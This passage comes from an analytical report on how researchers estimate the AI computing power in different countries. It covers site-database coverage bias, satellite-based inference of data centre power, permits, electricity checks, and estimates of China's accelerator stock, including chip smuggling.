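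The assumed delay before installation is one possible source of error. If the world's stock of chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, assuming no delay instead of three months would reduce the 46% to about 37%, and assuming six months would raise it to about 58%. The assumed type of chip is another possible source. For most sites, Epoch AI knows roughly how much power is available and infers the chips from what the owner was buying at the time. B200s do much more computing per watt than H100s, so a wrong guess about a large owner's chips would affect the estimates for all of its sites.

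The sales estimate adds its own error, and it isn't fully independent of the site data, because Epoch AI also used that data to estimate what xAI and Amazon own. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when it infers chips at a site. Otherwise, an error in a site estimate could carry over into the ownership figures, which would then seem to confirm the estimate.

The interval is so wide that, if 40 million H100e are in place, between about 8 million and 28 million could be unrecorded. The increase from 44% to 46% is too small to be strong evidence of progress since September. The increase from 26% is more convincing, because an error in the assumed delay, for example, would affect both figures in much the same way.

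### Is a small sample representative?

Pilz and colleagues acknowledged their low coverage but believed that the overall distribution in their dataset was "broadly representative". A small sample can be representative if every chip has the same chance of being in it, but researchers compiling site databases find some sites far more easily than others.

Suppose the world has 1,000 equally large sites, 600 of them in the United States. Researchers find 90% of the US sites and 30% of the rest, so their database has 540 US sites and 120 others. The database covers about two-thirds of all sites, but it puts the US share at 82% when the true share is 60%. If the researchers had found only 9% of the US sites and 3% of the others, they would have got the same 82%. The bias depends on the ratio between the two discovery rates, which total coverage doesn't show.

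The 2025 study checked its figure for China against an estimate by the market research firm IDC of all the 16-bit computing power in the country. The dataset contained between 10% and 20% of that total in each year from 2020 to 2024. Its coverage of the world was in the same range, so the researchers considered the country shares robust.

But if coverage is between 10% and 20%, it could still differ by a factor of two between China and the rest of the world. Dividing the dataset's world total by its estimated coverage gives a true total about five to ten times as large. IDC's figure for China at the end of 2024 would then be only 6% to 12% of the world's computing power, not 15%. That range is slightly too low because IDC's figure is a few months older than the dataset's total, but the study probably still overstated China's share. The 10% in Epoch AI's import data, which covers a longer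 period, also suggests this.

Changes over time are even less reliable. China's computing power grew 3.5-fold in the dataset during 2024 but only 1.7-fold in IDC's estimates, because the dataset's coverage of China doubled that year. The dataset also shows China with about 40% of the world total at the start of 2022, but the researchers were unsure whether this peak was real or caused by missing data. Excluding a single site, Colossus, would have lowered the US share in March 2025 from 75% to about 70%.

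The successor database has had a much larger bias towards the United States. The site data that Epoch AI published in June 2026 add up to about 4.9 million H100e in operation at the end of March, slightly less than the 5.2 million in its coverage calculation. Only three of the sites running then were outside the United States:

- DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, with about 280,000 H100e
- Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China, with 130,000
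- Oracle's Batam site in Indonesia, with 40,000

The United States therefore had 91% of the recorded computing power. The import data imply a US share of about 68% for chips sold before 2026. Combining the two shares gives a rough estimate of how much of each place's computing power the database had recorded.

| | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sold through 2025, H100e | 13.7 million | 6.5 million |
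| Running at recorded sites, March 2026, H100e | 4.5 million | 0.45 million |
| Coverage | 33% | 7% |

A chip in the United States was nearly five times as likely to be in the database as a chip elsewhere. Errors in the import data are unlikely to change this ratio much. If the US share of chips were 65%, the database would cover 34% of chips in the United States and 6% of chips elsewhere.

Epoch AI says that it prioritized the United States, and it has since been adding foreign sites. But local governments in many countries don't publish building permits online, and a search in English will miss some announcements. The database is more useful for setting a minimum for a country than for estimating its share of the world total. In Malaysia, DayOne Nusajaya alone has an estimated 473 megawatts of IT power, so the country has a substantial number of accelerators.

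Lists that focus on other countries can fill some of the gap. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviews 775 data centre projects outside the United States and finds that US companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. Investment is only a proxy for computing power, since some of the money may pay for buildings with few accelerators. Still, the result shows that even without US sites, a map based on each operator's home country would look quite different from a map based on location.

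### Counting cloud regions

Lists of cloud regions avoid most of the discovery problem. A region is a group of connected data centres in one area. Cloud companies let customers choose which region their work runs in and publish which chips customers can rent there, so researchers can check every region on offer.

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the cloud regions of three US providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) in October 2023. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the Nvidia GPU models they looked for. China had 27 of these 101 regions and the United States had 22. But eight of the nine regions that offered H100s were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. Most of China's 27 regions offered the V100, which dates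 from 2017.

Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues turned the method into an indicator for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025). Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu extended the census to nine providers with about 70% of the global market in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"). According to Digitpatrox's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 132 regions with AI accelerators, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union.

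The choice of providers and chips to count can change which countries appear to have AI regions. In South America, the first census found AI regions in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru, but the later one found them only in Brazil. Providers may have withdrawn their GPUs from the other three countries, but it seems more likely that the two censuses counted different companies or chips.

The most serious omission is quantity, because a region with a few hundred accelerators counts the same as one with hundreds of thousands. The United States has 20% of the 132 regions but, according to Epoch AI's import data, has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked ten experts, including three from large cloud providers, how many GPUs the regions had. None would or could give a number, though they generally agreed that US regions probably had more of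 any given chip. A census can therefore show that a country has some accelerators for rent, but it can't be used to estimate the country's share.

The census also leaves out sites whose accelerators the public can't rent through one of the chosen providers. Meta's Prometheus, for example, has about 770,000 H100e, more than all but a few sites in the world, and wouldn't be included.

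## What can be worked out from satellite images, permits and power?

Outsiders can often see the equipment that cools a data centre's chips, though not the chips themselves. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and at most modern AI data centres the cooling equipment stands on the roof or beside the building. By counting this equipment, researchers can estimate a site's electrical power, then how many chips that power could run, and finally their H100e, though each step adds error.

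### Recognising the building

From above, a data centre can look much like a warehouse or a factory, so Epoch AI looks for three kinds of equipment together. Cooling units appear as rectangles with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along the building. A substation, which connects the site to the grid, looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it, although in China it is often inside its own building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

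Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 show cleared land and new roofs at ten metres per pixel. Counting fans requires about 30 centimetres per pixel or finer, and recent images of that quality cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even a very large data centre from images alone unless they already know roughly where it is. Images are therefore much better for measuring known sites than for finding new ones.

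### From fans to chips

Epoch AI's cooling model uses manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products. It estimates how much heat a unit can remove from the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor area it covers. The conversion to electrical power is then simple arithmetic:

cooling capacity = capacity per unit × number of units

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

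total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at hyperscalers' sites and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has better information.

Another formula leads from IT power to the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

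The server overhead covers the other parts of the server, such as ordinary processors and memory. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74 to cover both overheads. It then converts the number of chips into H100e at the usual rates.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a good test of the first step. An image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts:

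144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the match is little evidence that the later steps are accurate. Dividing 210.5 megawatts by an overhead between 1 and 1.2 would give 175 to 210 megawatts of IT power, whereas Epoch AI's database entry, *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 megawatts for each of the site's three finished buildings. Google may have installed much more cooling than it needs, or the entry may leave out non-AI computing. Either way, even a nearly exact estimate of cooling capacity can be 2.7 times the IT power that matters for counting chips.

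### Six estimates for Abilene

Far more evidence is available for Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that Oracle equips for OpenAI. Epoch AI has six estimates of each building's total power. Some are direct reports of power capacity, and others come from the cooling and chip models. The six estimates range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

The chip count for this site comes from the developer, Crusoe, and doesn't depend on the cooling model. Crusoe disclosed 50,000 Blackwell GPUs per building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. It also reported 103 megawatts of IT power per building, or 2,060 watts per GPU, which is close to the 2,080 watts that Epoch AI estimates for B200. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* converts the 50,000 GPUs into about 127,000 H100e per building.

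In September 2026, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, which is exactly six times 103 megawatts. The match supports the count of finished buildings, but both companies are probably quoting the same design figure, so it isn't a second measurement of power.

IT power and total power are easy to mix up. A building at Abilene has about 1,230 H100e per megawatt of IT power but only 864 per megawatt of total power. Epoch AI's rough check on CoreWeave's fleet applied the rate of 864 to CoreWeave's 850 megawatts and got 734,000 H100e. But CoreWeave appears to report IT power, and the IT rate would give about 1.05 million. That is too high, because much of CoreWeave's fleet is older than Abilene's, but the check still supports the main estimate less than it seemed to.

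### What power leaves open

As with CoreWeave, a site's power isn't enough to identify which chips it runs. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 68,000 H100s or about 48,000 B200s. The B200s would provide 77% more computing power in total, but the buildings might look identical from above.

The differences between real sites are much larger. The table uses Epoch AI's entries for seven sites, including *Alibaba Zhangbei*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

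| Site | Estimated chips | IT power, MW | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Ascend 910C, some 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Google Omaha, US | Four types of TPU | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, US | B200 | 369 | 446,000 | 1,210 |
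| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, US | B200 | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Stargate Abilene, US | B200 and B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |

A megawatt at Abilene supports more than six times as much computing power as one at Zhangbei. If researchers knew the electrical power of both sites exactly but assumed that the sites had the same chips, their estimate of computing power would be badly wrong for at least one site.

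Zhangbei may already be an example. In the site data Epoch AI published in June 2026, it had about 130,000 H100e, but the mid-July entry gives 32,000. The most likely reason is a new assumption about the chips, since the site's 169 megawatts could run about 115,000 H100s. The revision also lowers the database's estimated coverage of chips outside the United States from 7% to about 5%.

Epoch AI usually infers which chips a building holds from what its owner was buying when it opened, so the estimate depends heavily on the opening date. Google's first building at Omaha, which has 79 megawatts of power, opened in 2024 and counts as 40,000 H100e. The third has the same power but probably opened in June 2026, and it counts as 111,000 because Google was buying better TPUs by then. The method also depends on knowing who owns the chips, which images rarely show. Epoch AI thinks the owner at Bayin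 Ulanqab is "possibly" ByteDance. If the chips there were H20s rather than Ascends, the site would have about 42,000 H100e at Zhangbei's rate, a third of the current estimate.

Satellite images taken early in construction, before the roof goes on, can sometimes show from the foundations how many rows of racks the operator plans to install.

### How accurate are the power estimates?

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. Where it had some other reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value.

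Epoch AI's 80% range for a site's IT power is a factor of 1.4 either side of its estimate. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, that is about 71 to 140 megawatts.

The range from 77% to 118% probably overstates the model's accuracy. The largest error was bigger before Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data it was tested against. A fair test would need sites that were not used in the adjustment. The reference sites are also all sites with published figures, so the model may be less accurate for unfamiliar designs in countries that publish less.

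The estimates for xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis are much less precise. A Federation of American Scientists report gives Epoch AI's range as roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published expected capacity of 300. The report's author had worked on Epoch AI's images, so the comparison isn't independent.

The worst known error came from mistaking air-cooled equipment for cooling towers. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes a closed loop in which hot water flows to cooling fins beside the building and 172 fans, each 20 feet across, blow air over them. A cooling tower can remove far more heat per fan because it evaporates some of its water. Omaha's towers remove about 15 megawatts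 per fan, whereas each Fairwater fan supports only about 2 megawatts of IT power if all 172 serve the first building.

Epoch AI now puts that building at 369 megawatts of IT power, a quarter of the first result, and doesn't list the cooling model among its sources for the site. A public projection was also too high. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected in *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) that four buildings would use 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027, but warned that this figure was more speculative than its other estimates. The latest projection is 2.26 gigawatts of IT power, or about 2.7 gigawatts in total at a peak PUE of 1.2, for 11 buildings in 2028. The projection changed partly because Microsoft redesigned most of the site.

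Amazon's standard data centres cause the opposite problem, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI has to rely on other evidence for them because its cooling model doesn't cover them. This may have contributed to the overestimate of Trainium2 chips, which drew on counts at two Amazon campuses. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

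### Permits, announcements and opening dates

US data centres normally need an air quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. The permit documents usually list the number of generators and the power of each, and sometimes include blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name. Operators often install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, but some install much less, especially at the largest AI sites, so adding up the generators' capacity can underestimate the site's peak power.

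A permit also records what a company may build, which can differ from what it does build. In 2024, xAI was allowed 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35, so an estimate of the site's power based on the permit would have missed more than half of the turbines. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

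Forecasts from grid operators have the same weakness. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, planned for 1,480 megawatts of Microsoft demand at Fairwater's location in 2026. Epoch AI expects the first two buildings to have only 737 megawatts of IT power by early 2027.

Company announcements can also be premature. Khazna, which is building a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that workers hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It originally promised to open the site in the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the opening date for the first phase.

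A site can also look ready in images before it is, because fitting out the inside takes time. Fairwater's first building looked complete in January 2026, but Microsoft didn't announce its opening until April. At Abilene, the third and fourth buildings looked complete on 24 March. Four weeks later, Oracle said 200 megawatts were operational, enough for only the first two buildings. Epoch AI had already suspected that the newer buildings weren't fully running because there were fewer parked cars.

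With no announcement to rely on, Epoch AI assumed that Abilene's last two buildings would take as long as an earlier building to go from a similar stage of construction to operation, and counted them as running from 1 November 2026. That assumption adds about 255,000 H100e, more than the whole estimate for Omaha.

### Horinger, a site without US permits

Researchers have less paperwork to draw on for sites in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia mainly from satellite images and estimates of Huawei's chip sales.

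The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers, probably too few for powerful AI servers, so Cottier and Bye left them out. The cooling model gave 286 megawatts of IT power for the four apparently complete buildings in the other zones.

Small visual clues showed which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that the blades were turning. Moving objects can leave these ghosts when a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. By August 2026, three of the four buildings appeared to be in use. For the fourth, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies on a local government announcement that the building had completed an official acceptance filing around 23 September. Epoch AI allows another three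 months to install the servers, which gives an opening date in late December.

Epoch AI then reduces the power figure from 286 megawatts to 217 to allow for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76%. The three running buildings account for 170 megawatts of this. But the 76% is for the whole Horinger New Area, which has other data centres as well as Huawei's. If Huawei had filled every rack, the three buildings would use about 224 megawatts and have about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

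To estimate which chips were installed, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei used what it was selling four months earlier. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. The 90% interval for their combined computing power is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, almost a fourfold range.

A comparison with Huawei's total sales doesn't narrow the estimate's range much. The estimate implies that the site would have about 11% of all 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which seems plausible. But even the top of the range would require only about 20%, which is also possible.

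The Horinger estimate is still precise enough to show that Colossus 2 has much more computing power. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much on the central estimates, and about eight times as much if Horinger is at the top of its interval. A comparison between Horinger and Bayin Ulanqab is much less certain, because Bayin Ulanqab's estimate of 123,000 H100e is well inside Horinger's interval.

### Drones, heat and site visits

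Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video, which can show equipment from the side and help identify the type of cooling. Its estimate for Fairwater Atlanta combines drone images with the cooling model and Microsoft's disclosures. Drone video might have prevented the mistake at Fairwater Wisconsin, where the overhead view was misleading. But the drone has to fly near the site, which is much harder to arrange in China than in Georgia.

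Some drones also carry thermal cameras. An ordinary image can show that a site has 100 chillers but not how hard they are working. Heat from the chillers, roofs and substations could help show whether a finished building is running. Satellites may soon do this on a larger scale. SatVu launched a thermal satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. At that resolution, one of Omaha's 5.5-metre fans would be less than two pixels wide, so the images would be better for seeing which buildings are warm than for counting equipment. The Federation of American Scientists still treats thermal imagery of data centres as a subject for future research. Even an exact measurement of heat would only give the power in use, and analysts would still have to guess which chips were using it.

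Visits can reveal things that no image shows. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a trip to Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab planned for up to 800 megawatts of IT power. The visitors found that its cooling design has no central chillers, so an analyst who looked for rows of chillers might underestimate the campus. They also learned that the developer is building all four phases for two internet companies. The surrounding zone had 22 data centre projects, according to a local report, and outsiders are unlikely to tour them all.

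### Checking the total against national electricity use

National electricity figures could in principle provide a check on the number of chips without anyone having to find each site. The main difficulty is that they cover data centres of every kind. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 403 very large US data centres used at least 2.1% of the country's electricity between May 2024 and April 2025. Guidi and colleagues selected these sites by size, and such sites also store files and run websites, although Shah (2026) calls them AI data centres in the headline *Over 400 American AI Data Centers Use As Much Electricity As Wisconsin*.

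Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all US data centres together used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and projected 6.7% to 12% for 2028, as AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* reports. The United States uses roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 460 gigawatts, so 4.4% is about 20 gigawatts.

Accelerators used too little of the electricity consumed by US data centres in 2023 for that total to be a useful check on chip counts. Even if each of the roughly 3.2 million Nvidia and Google chips sold in 2022 and 2023 had needed as much power as an H100, together they would have drawn less than 5 gigawatts, with perhaps 3 gigawatts of that in the United States. Having 20% more or fewer chips would have changed US data centre consumption by only about 3%.

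The check should work better for 2026. The largest recorded sites average 1,080 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, the roughly 33 million H100e sold by the middle of the year would need about 31 gigawatts of IT power. If 72% of them are in the United States and peak PUE is 1.2, the US chips would draw about 26 gigawatts at full load, or nearly 6% of the country's average electricity use. Older, less efficient chips would raise this figure, and chips not yet installed would lower it.

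If the sales estimate were twice the true number, US demand at full load would be about 13 gigawatts lower than calculated. Good national data for 2026 could probably reveal an error that large. A 15% error would change demand by only 4 gigawatts, which uncertainty about the chips' average power use could easily mask. They would use about 16 gigawatts if they averaged 60% of their maximum power and about 21 if they averaged 80%.

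National electricity estimates are also only partly independent of chip counts. Berkeley Lab bases its figure largely on shipments of servers and other equipment rather than on metered electricity use, and the International Energy Agency's worldwide estimates have a similar weakness. An error in the shipment data could therefore affect both the electricity estimate and the chip count it is meant to check.

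State electricity sales may be a better test of chip estimates where large sites cluster. *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) reports that hyperscale sites account for at least 10% of the electricity sold in at least four states. A large error in the estimated number of running chips would be easier to notice there than in the national total, although researchers would still have to separate AI from other computing.

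## How many accelerators are in China?

China probably had nearly 5 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025, with a combined computing power of about 1.8 million H100e. Researchers estimate these figures by adding up legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD, sales by Chinese chip designers, and chips smuggled in despite US export controls. Sales figures cover the legal imports and much of the domestic production. Smuggled chips add the most uncertainty because researchers can estimate their number only from court cases, press reports and gaps in trade data.

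The table is based on ChinaTalk's supply-side count, the most detailed public attempt.

| Source of chips | Chips (approx.) | H100e, central estimate | H100e, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 2.0 million | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese designers | 2.4 million | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled | 0.4 million | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Total in China | 4.8 million | 1.82 million | |

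ChinaTalk gives no interval for this total. If the errors in the three parts are unrelated, the interval would be very roughly 1.4 million to 2.7 million H100e. ChinaTalk's headline figure of 2.8 million is higher than this total because it also includes about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Smuggled chips make up about 8% of the accelerators in this count but 25% of the computing power, because smugglers have little reason to move weak chips. The number of chips in China is therefore easier to estimate than their computing power.

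Epoch AI's total is similar to ChinaTalk's, partly because two differences cancel out. Epoch's figures imply 1.1 to 1.2 million H100e of legal imports and domestic chips, less than ChinaTalk's 1.37 million, but its estimate of smuggled chips is higher, at 660,000 H100e.

### Legal imports and Chinese designs

| Chip or designer | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
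| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| AMD (two models) | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 71,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 27,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 26,000 |
| Five smaller designers | 195,000 | 37,000 |

ChinaTalk is most confident in its estimate of legal imports. Nearly all H20s, H800s and A800s went to China, but Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, so ChinaTalk had to estimate China's share. That causes most of the uncertainty in the legal import estimate. ChinaTalk takes its Nvidia and Huawei figures from Epoch AI's data, so its count is a poor check on Epoch AI's.

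These imports don't include the more powerful H200, which Nvidia was preparing to export to China in 2026. US licences reportedly allow each customer up to 75,000 H200s (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). If the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong reached the mainland, they would more than double the computing power of China's legal imports.

Huawei accounts for over three-quarters of the computing power from domestic chips, so errors in estimates of its output matter far more than errors for any other Chinese designer. T-Head sold about 470,000 chips, but they have only a seventh as much computing power as Huawei's 910Cs.

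Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on rated performance. ChinaTalk's figures also put Huawei ahead in legal sales, with 701,000 H100e to Nvidia's 441,000. But known smuggling cases overwhelmingly involve Nvidia chips, and adding ChinaTalk's 452,000 smuggled H100e would bring Nvidia's total to about 893,000, ahead of Huawei's.

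### Estimating smuggling from known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most thorough public estimate of smuggling. It covers chips that physically entered China through the end of 2025 and uses two models. One starts from chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains, and the other from sales within China. Since smuggled chips have to leave one market and enter the other, both models should give roughly the same total.

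For the diversion model, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and investigative journalism. It left out attempts that were known to have failed.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Servers from Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Some of these allegations may be false or exaggerated, and many other cases have presumably escaped notice. Epoch AI adjusts for both:

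smuggled H100e = alleged H100e × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case reached China, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed case. It then subtracts roughly another 20% in case the reports are inaccurate. Using the middle of each range reduces the 282,000 H100e to about 150,000.

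The detection rate matters much more. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, which would turn 150,000 into roughly 600,000. At 10% the total would be 1.5 million, and at 80% it would be 190,000. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone can therefore account for nearly the whole width of that interval.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for AI chip smuggling. Epoch AI drew on estimates of the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and argues that detection should be easier than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can also reveal earlier shipments. It gives a range of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. With 60% as the upper limit, the low end of the simple calculation above would be about 250,000 instead of 190,000.

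The result also depends heavily on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. Without them, the same calculation with a 25% detection rate would give only about 100,000 H100e. An estimate made this way before those cases became public could have been wrong by a factor of six, unless it assumed a much lower detection rate. Another case of that size would raise the estimate sharply again.

### Estimating smuggling from resellers

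The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI uses a 90% interval of 38 to 150 sellers. For 2025, it widens the interval to 20 to 200 sellers because journalists published fewer counts that year. It assumes each seller sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit for the months in 2025 when the United States blocked H20 sales. It also assumes that 57% to 96% of smuggled chips go through sellers whom reporters could find.

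The middle of the 2024 range is about 75 sellers, each selling about 1,600 chips a year, or 120,000 between them. If these sellers handled 82% of the trade, Epoch AI's median assumption, the whole trade would be about 146,000 chips.

Sales volume per seller is the most uncertain input, since its upper limit is almost 60 times its lower one. The lower limit is close to the average in press reports, about 200 chips a year. At that volume, 75 sellers would move only 15,000 chips. Most of the estimate therefore depends on some sellers being much larger. Reporters did find single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, but they are more likely to notice large deals.

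The seller count is also uncertain. The Wall Street Journal identified over 70 distributors in 2024 but was in direct contact with only 25. Some of the others may have had nothing to sell, and larger dealers may not have advertised.

Over both years, the resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Does combining the models justify a narrower range?

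Epoch AI combines the two results by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion model because some of its cases come with specific quantities.

| Model | Median H100e | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million | 9 |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million | 10 |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 5.5 |

Averaging narrows the interval because a very high draw from one model is usually paired with a more ordinary draw from the other. It also raises the median because both distributions have a long tail of high values that pulls the average up. A rough recalculation using independent draws from the two published distributions gives almost exactly Epoch AI's combined result, which suggests that Epoch's simulation treats the two models' errors as largely independent.

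The two models' estimates aren't fully independent. Both models use five of the same smaller cases as evidence, and some of the smuggled servers that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may have been those in the Supermicro indictment. Both also depend on what journalists and investigators happened to find, so both estimates could be too high if a few spectacular reports exaggerated the trade.

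A more cautious method would take each draw from one model or the other instead of averaging the two. This treats them as competing explanations, either of which could be badly wrong. With slightly more weight on the diversion model, the published ranges would give a median of about 600,000 and a 90% interval of roughly 190,000 to 1.9 million. The evidence from resellers makes a very low or very high total somewhat less likely, but it probably doesn't justify cutting the relative width of the interval almost in half.

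### How independent are the other estimates?

Epoch AI took much of its resale model from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk then used this estimate for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025.

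| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | about 140,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | none | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | none | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | none | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The 2024 H100e figures in the first two columns describe the same chips. ChinaTalk counted each chip as one H100e, but about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were weaker A100s. Using Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

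Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is higher than ChinaTalk's, partly because it includes 30% more chips and partly because Epoch AI assumes about half of them were Blackwells. Some evidence supports this assumption. The Supermicro indictment includes B200s, and *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a Financial Times report from July 2025, found Chinese distributors selling B200s alongside H100s and H200s.

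The three estimates therefore amount to successive versions of one model. The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates both include the CNAS assumptions about sellers and the Financial Times and Supermicro evidence. Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst also gave Epoch AI feedback on its report. Agreement between the estimates is much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate methods would be.

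Smuggling estimates can also change quickly. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. The median in their later CNAS estimate for that year was 11 times as high.

Grunewald and Fist made a partly separate estimate from 132 listings for export-controlled chips that they found on three Chinese websites. Among sellers who gave their stock, those selling whole servers reported about 1,200 chips on average, and those selling individual cards reported about 400. Applying these averages to all the listings gives a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist consider the data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings may be fake and the largest sales probably never appear online.

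### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that three people connected to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, conspired to divert servers worth $2.5 billion to Chinese customers. The indictment doesn't name Supermicro itself, according to the think tank FDD (2026). In response to earlier reports of smuggling, the company had said it follows "all US export control requirements".

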